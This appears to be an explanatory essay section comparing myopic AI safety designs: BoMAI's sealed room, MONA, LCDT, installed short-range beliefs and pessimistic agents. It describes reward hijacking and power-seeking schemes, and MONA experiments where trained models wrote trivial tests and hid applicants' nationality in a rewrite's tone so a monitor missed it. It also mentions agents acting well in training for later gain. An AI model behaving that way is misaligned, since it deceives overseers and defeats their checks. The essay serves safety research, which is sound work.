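Even someone who thinks the short-range prior is false might want a system to believe it, because the rewards from schemes for gaining power tend to come late. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) warn that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner could take control of the process that gives it reward, neutralise anyone able to interfere, and collect the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. They call this reward hijacking.

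Suppose a system gets 1 unit of reward a day for doing its job. It could instead stop working for 100 days while it gains control of its own reward, then give itself 10 units a day. The scheme's total reward would overtake that of honest work on day 112. A system that assumes its actions have no effects beyond 30 days counts only the lost reward, so it keeps working.

Engineers can get this result in three ways, which people often confuse. They can change the system's surroundings so that its actions have only short-range effects. They can leave its beliefs accurate and train it to pursue only near-term reward. Or they can make it believe that its actions have only short-range effects when they know this is false.

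### A sealed room

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) takes the first approach. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the fuller account. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the agent receives no reward for any remaining steps.

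BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves the room after all of that episode's rewards have been given. Gaining power outside therefore can't raise the reward that BoMAI is maximising. The room would need glass and concrete walls separated by near-vacuums, which Cohen and colleagues consider affordable for a nation or a large company.

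The belief is true, so nobody has to protect it from evidence. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep to its task even if it became omniscient and saw how to hijack its reward.

To help BoMAI learn how its world works, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes. BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while consulting the mentor less and less. The proof is for an idealised learner that nobody could run, because it considers an enormous set of possible environments, including simulations of the whole world.

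### Two hypotheses about the reward

A true belief is useful only if the agent comes to hold it. BoMAI's data don't settle whether its reward is the number that the operator gives or the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the episode. On the second hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the prior has to decide between them, as with worlds S and L.

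BoMAI's prior favours the harmless hypothesis by limiting memory. Each candidate environment is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has two work tapes. One has a limited length ℓ, and the machine can use it at any time. The other is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The machine can print observations and rewards only during an episode.

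A machine that models the operator's reward can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and bring it up to date afterwards on the long tape. A machine that models the stored number has to work out what will happen outside before it prints the reward, and it has only the short tape for that. The prior penalises this extra space:

w ∝ β^Space / (S² N_S), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

S is the number of internal states the machine has, N_S is the number of machines with that many states, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two models differ only in the space they need, which is 1,000 bits for the harmless one and 1,010 for the other. The harmless model starts with an advantage of about 1,000 to 1 if β is ½, and 10 billion to 1 if β is 0.1.

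The outside world keeps changing after the door shuts, but nothing that happens there can reach the room, so modelling it as frozen causes no errors about the reward. This prior also doesn't assume that effects are short-range. With 30-day episodes, a model of world L would need only about 30 bits on the short tape, because it could keep the rest of the 400-day record on the long one. BoMAI could therefore learn that skipping a service causes damage in a later episode, but it would still skip the service because later episodes don't count toward its objective.

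### What the safety theorem needs

Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the reward it models does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their *Space Requirements Assumption* says that any model that is not benign, but is accurate enough about what BoMAI will actually see, needs more space than the true environment. Theorem 5 then states that

as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign) → 1

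BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, which eventually becomes accurate. If β is small enough, that model probably also ends up using no more space than the true environment. For example, if the true environment starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all the larger models, the chance that a larger one keeps becoming the most probable is below 1 in 1,000. Under the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more space than the true environment must be benign.

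The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before then, chiefly that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its reward. A very small β also slows learning. Suppose the true model needs 100 bits more than some simpler, wrong model. If β is 0.1, the true model starts out 10¹⁰⁰ times less probable. To catch up, it needs about 332 observations that are each twice as probable under it as under the wrong model.

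There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection for reinforcement learning. For each task, they found the smallest neural network used by any agent with an above-median score on a public leaderboard, measuring size by the network's widest layer. Larger tasks generally went with larger networks. The network for Pendulum, whose state has 3 dimensions, had a width of 8, while the networks for two walking tasks with 24 dimensions had widths of 400 and 1,600. The fourfold gap between tasks of the same size suggests that the measure is crude, and programmers may have chosen larger networks than they needed. The ten tasks also don't test how the memory requirement changes when one environment contains another, as the outside world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues suggest that test as a next step and don't claim to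 have settled the matter.

Even if everything works, BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator, so it may give answers that are persuasive but wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the previous answer. But the operator may act on the answer after leaving the room, so the answer can have distant effects even though the room removes BoMAI's incentive to seek them. A maintenance plan that looks excellent in the room could ruin a machine a year later, and BoMAI has no incentive to prevent that.

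### Accurate beliefs with a limited objective

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent's objective but not its beliefs. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent uses a plan that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward for something its designers don't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that follow an action. In MONA, training pushes the agent towards the action a that maximises

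rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on proper tests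 the researchers had held back.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an English teacher with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. An automatic monitor that penalised any mention of nationality detected almost none of this.

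The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the switch did not change its score.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. The hack became more likely as the researchers lengthened the planning horizon. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

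These are small tests that the researchers designed to provoke reward hacking, and the two with language models had only two steps per episode. Another test, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues published code for replicating the grid experiments, but the language models' training procedure includes proprietary details, so outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly.

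### How much depends on the overseer

Daniel Filan questioned the programming result in a podcast interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA. Filan asked why short-sighted training would discourage trivial tests, since they can be correct. Lindner replied that the grading model probably also gave somewhat higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the imperfect grader a fair stand-in for a human who finds repetitive tests odd without knowing why. If the grader did score thorough tests higher, the result depends on the hack looking at least slightly worse than honest work at the first step.

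The overseer must also avoid rewarding good outcomes reached by bad means. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The first-step model soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned.

An overseer who only imagines the outcome could make the same mistake. Filan points out that an overseer who doesn't notice that a step will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. The danger is an overseer who can tell that the step will lead to a high reward but not that the reason for the reward is bad. Lindner thinks this partial understanding is less likely than the other two cases, but agrees that it could happen if the approval came from a prediction market.

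This dependence on the overseer also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer might never have approved it. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgements as the approval signal, to find out how far it could surpass the amateur.

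Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on its overseer. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. But they advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough.

The engineers' approval, like any score based on expected results, can discourage the maintenance system from skipping only if they suspect late damage. If they don't, the system will skip even if it predicts the damage itself. The engineers could still find an accurate prediction by asking the system what it expects on day 400, but they would need to reward honest answers separately.

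### Short-sighted goals with long-range plans

A short-sighted objective does not always produce short-sighted behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now and takes 10 units from the agent in the next episode. An agent that counts only its own episode's reward should press it, unless it treats its choice as evidence about what its predecessor did. It can do this when each agent knows that the others reason in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and it ends up with −9. If it refrains, so did its predecessor, and it gets 0. Such an agent will therefore refrain, although it cares only about the present episode.

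An agent's uncertainty about which step it is on can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. The agent will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that it is past step 1,000. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether it is still in training might behave well for the sake of what it could do after deployment.

In these examples, reasonable beliefs give an agent with a short-sighted goal a reason to act far-sightedly. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore suggests a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never wonder who or where it is and would always cheat on deals with copies of itself. Standard causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, has most of the desired properties. But an agent using it would have a reason to rewrite itself, because agents with other decision theories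 do better on many problems.

### An agent that assumes it cannot influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a more specific modification, in which an agent acts as if its choices had no effect on the decisions of other agents, including its own later self. The agent takes a causal diagram and removes the influence of its present decision on every other agent's decision. It then predicts what those agents will do based on how likely it was to take each action before it decided.

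Suppose the system needs a person to open a door. The person opens it 90% of the time when asked and never otherwise, and the system's prior chance of asking is 30%. An ordinary planner calculates that asking raises the chance of an open door from 0 to 90%. An LCDT agent calculates the chance as 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, whether it asks or not, so it won't ask if asking takes any effort.

By the same calculation, the LCDT agent has no reason to deceive. Lying to an overseer helps only if it changes what the overseer does, and the agent assumes that lying can't do this. A long scheme also looks useless to the agent if it relies on its later self to carry out the rest.

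LCDT is narrower than a short-range prior because an LCDT agent still accounts for physical effects, however delayed. In world L it would service the machine, because a bearing is not an agent. It would miss the cost of a skipped service if that cost came from a customer who read the maintenance log a year later and cancelled a contract.

Critics' most direct objection to the proposal is that useful work usually involves other people. An agent that can't expect people to answer its requests is a poor assistant. It also has no reason to seek an overseer's approval, because approval is someone else's decision, which the agent assumes it can't influence. LCDT is therefore hard to combine with MONA.

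Defenders accept that such an agent would make a bad assistant but propose another use for it. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* argues that LCDT agents could be competitive as simulators of something like HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent would have no incentive to alter the people it was simulating. A critic replies that the simulation would contain agents, and that the LCDT agent would simulate them badly because it would assume that nothing it changed elsewhere in the simulation could affect them.

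Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an agent. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 simulated copies of the LCDT agent and writes a simple program that rewards each copy for one particular action. The program is too simple to count as an agent, so an LCDT agent still takes into account how its action affects the reward. If the original thinks it may be one of the copies, it has a reason to take the action the attacker rewards.

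### What it takes to keep a false belief

A false belief that engineers install works as a safety measure only if it survives what the system learns afterwards. Suppose the engineers think world L has a probability of 1 in 100 but give the system a credence of 1 in a million. Two independent repair reports, each 100 times as probable in world L as in world S, would raise that credence to about 1 in 100. A system that reads widely will find such reports, and a capable planner has no reason to keep a false belief that makes its plans worse.

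The engineers could try to keep the evidence against this assumption from the system. Removing the manuals and repair logs would not be enough, because the system could calculate the damage from how fast a scratch deepens and how thick the metal is. To protect the false assumption, the engineers would have to hide many facts that the system needs for its work.

They could instead set the credence in world L to exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. Suppose machines in both worlds also break down at random on 1% of days. If the real world is L and the system skips every day, the machine will break down every day from day 400 onwards. The system can only attribute this to chance, even though the probability of 30 chance breakdowns in a row is 10⁻⁶⁰. If it has other hypotheses, such as sabotage or a broken sensor, it will come to believe one of those and repair the wrong thing.

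### One credence for schemes and for harm

A false short-range belief also makes the system overlook distant harm. Let c be the probability it gives to any strong effect on day 400. Suppose a scheme for gaining control loses the system 1 unit now and would gain it 10,000 units on that day. The system will reject the scheme only if c is below 1 in 10,000, but it will service the machine only if c is above 1 in 300, so no value of c gives both results.

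If the scheme returned only 100 units, any c between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100 would work. So a single credence can prevent the scheme without causing neglect only if the scheme returns less per unit of cost than avoiding the harm does. But the schemes that worry people most have enormous returns. A supplier who learns of the false belief can also exploit it by delaying the harm.

### The defenders' replies

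In reply, LCDT's defenders suggest reading the assumption as a description of what the agent tries to do, rather than as a belief. The system could keep an accurate model for predictions and use an edited one, with some of the links cut, only for choosing actions. It would then have no false belief for evidence to correct, and the engineers could read the accurate forecasts.

This is a good answer to the problem of keeping the belief, but it works by turning a false belief into a limited objective, so the system will still skip every service. The engineers also have to make sure the system never starts using its accurate model to choose actions.

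In the discussion under *Open Problems with Myopia*, one commenter feels "a sense of doom" about controlling powerful systems by keeping them dumb in selected ways, and suspects that making sure an agent reasons this way would be about as hard as giving it the right goals. The reply is that the agent might only seem dumb to us, and might itself think that agents who make deals with their copies are giving up reward for nothing. That may be true of unusual decision problems, where people disagree about which choice is rational. It is less convincing when a system's actions wear down a bearing, because a system that assumes there is no wear is factually wrong.

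A defender could add that unplanned harm is better than planned harm. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about MONA. They admit that a short-sighted agent could stumble on the first step of a long reward hack, but consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for one. This seems right for schemes to seize power, which need many coordinated steps that are unlikely to happen by accident. But wear needs no coordination, so in world L every skip does its full damage whether or not anyone planned it.

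### Assuming the worst instead

Cohen and Hutter have also designed a pessimistic agent, which makes the opposite kind of error. It considers possible environments from most to least probable, keeping each one until their combined probability passes a threshold. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward in any of the environments it has kept, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can hand decisions to a human mentor.

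Suppose the agent's credence is 1 in 1,000 for world L and the rest is for world S. World S alone meets a threshold of 99%, so the agent skips the service. With a threshold of 99.95%, the agent must also keep L. In the worst case, skipping then loses 300 and servicing loses 1, so the agent services the machine, even though the expected damage from skipping is only 0.3. Pessimism makes the system accept a loss to avoid an unfamiliar danger that probably isn't there, whereas a false short-range belief makes it ignore such a danger even when it is real.

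Pessimism gives less guidance when every option could be harmful. If the agent also keeps world L′, where servicing causes the late damage, the worst case is 301 for servicing and 300 for skipping. The agent would then skip because of a one-unit difference, unless it asked the mentor, who may know more about bearings.

### What each design loses

The table compares the designs, using the maintenance system where its numbers apply.

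| Design | If the world is short-range | If actions have strong late effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed room (BoMAI) | The cost of the room, and any task that needs contact with the outside during an episode | 299 units per skip if the damage falls in a later episode, plus any harm from the operator acting on bad advice |
| Limited objective with approval (MONA) | The overseer's time, and good plans that the overseer doesn't understand | 299 units per skip if the overseer overlooks the damage, nothing if the approval takes full account of it |
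| False short-range belief | Nothing while the belief happens to be true | 299 units per skip, with no forecast to warn the engineers |
| No influence on other agents (LCDT) | Most tasks that involve asking, persuading or working with people | Nothing extra from wear in a bearing, but any late cost that depends on another agent's decision |
| Pessimistic agent | 1 unit per unnecessary service, and the mentor's time | Little if world L is among the environments it keeps, 299 units per skip if it is not |

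Making a system believe that its actions have only short-range effects works as a safety measure only in environments where actions can have large late effects. Those are also the environments where the false belief does the most damage. The belief seems least harmful where all effects are short-range, but there it is true, and the system has no distant scheme to give up.
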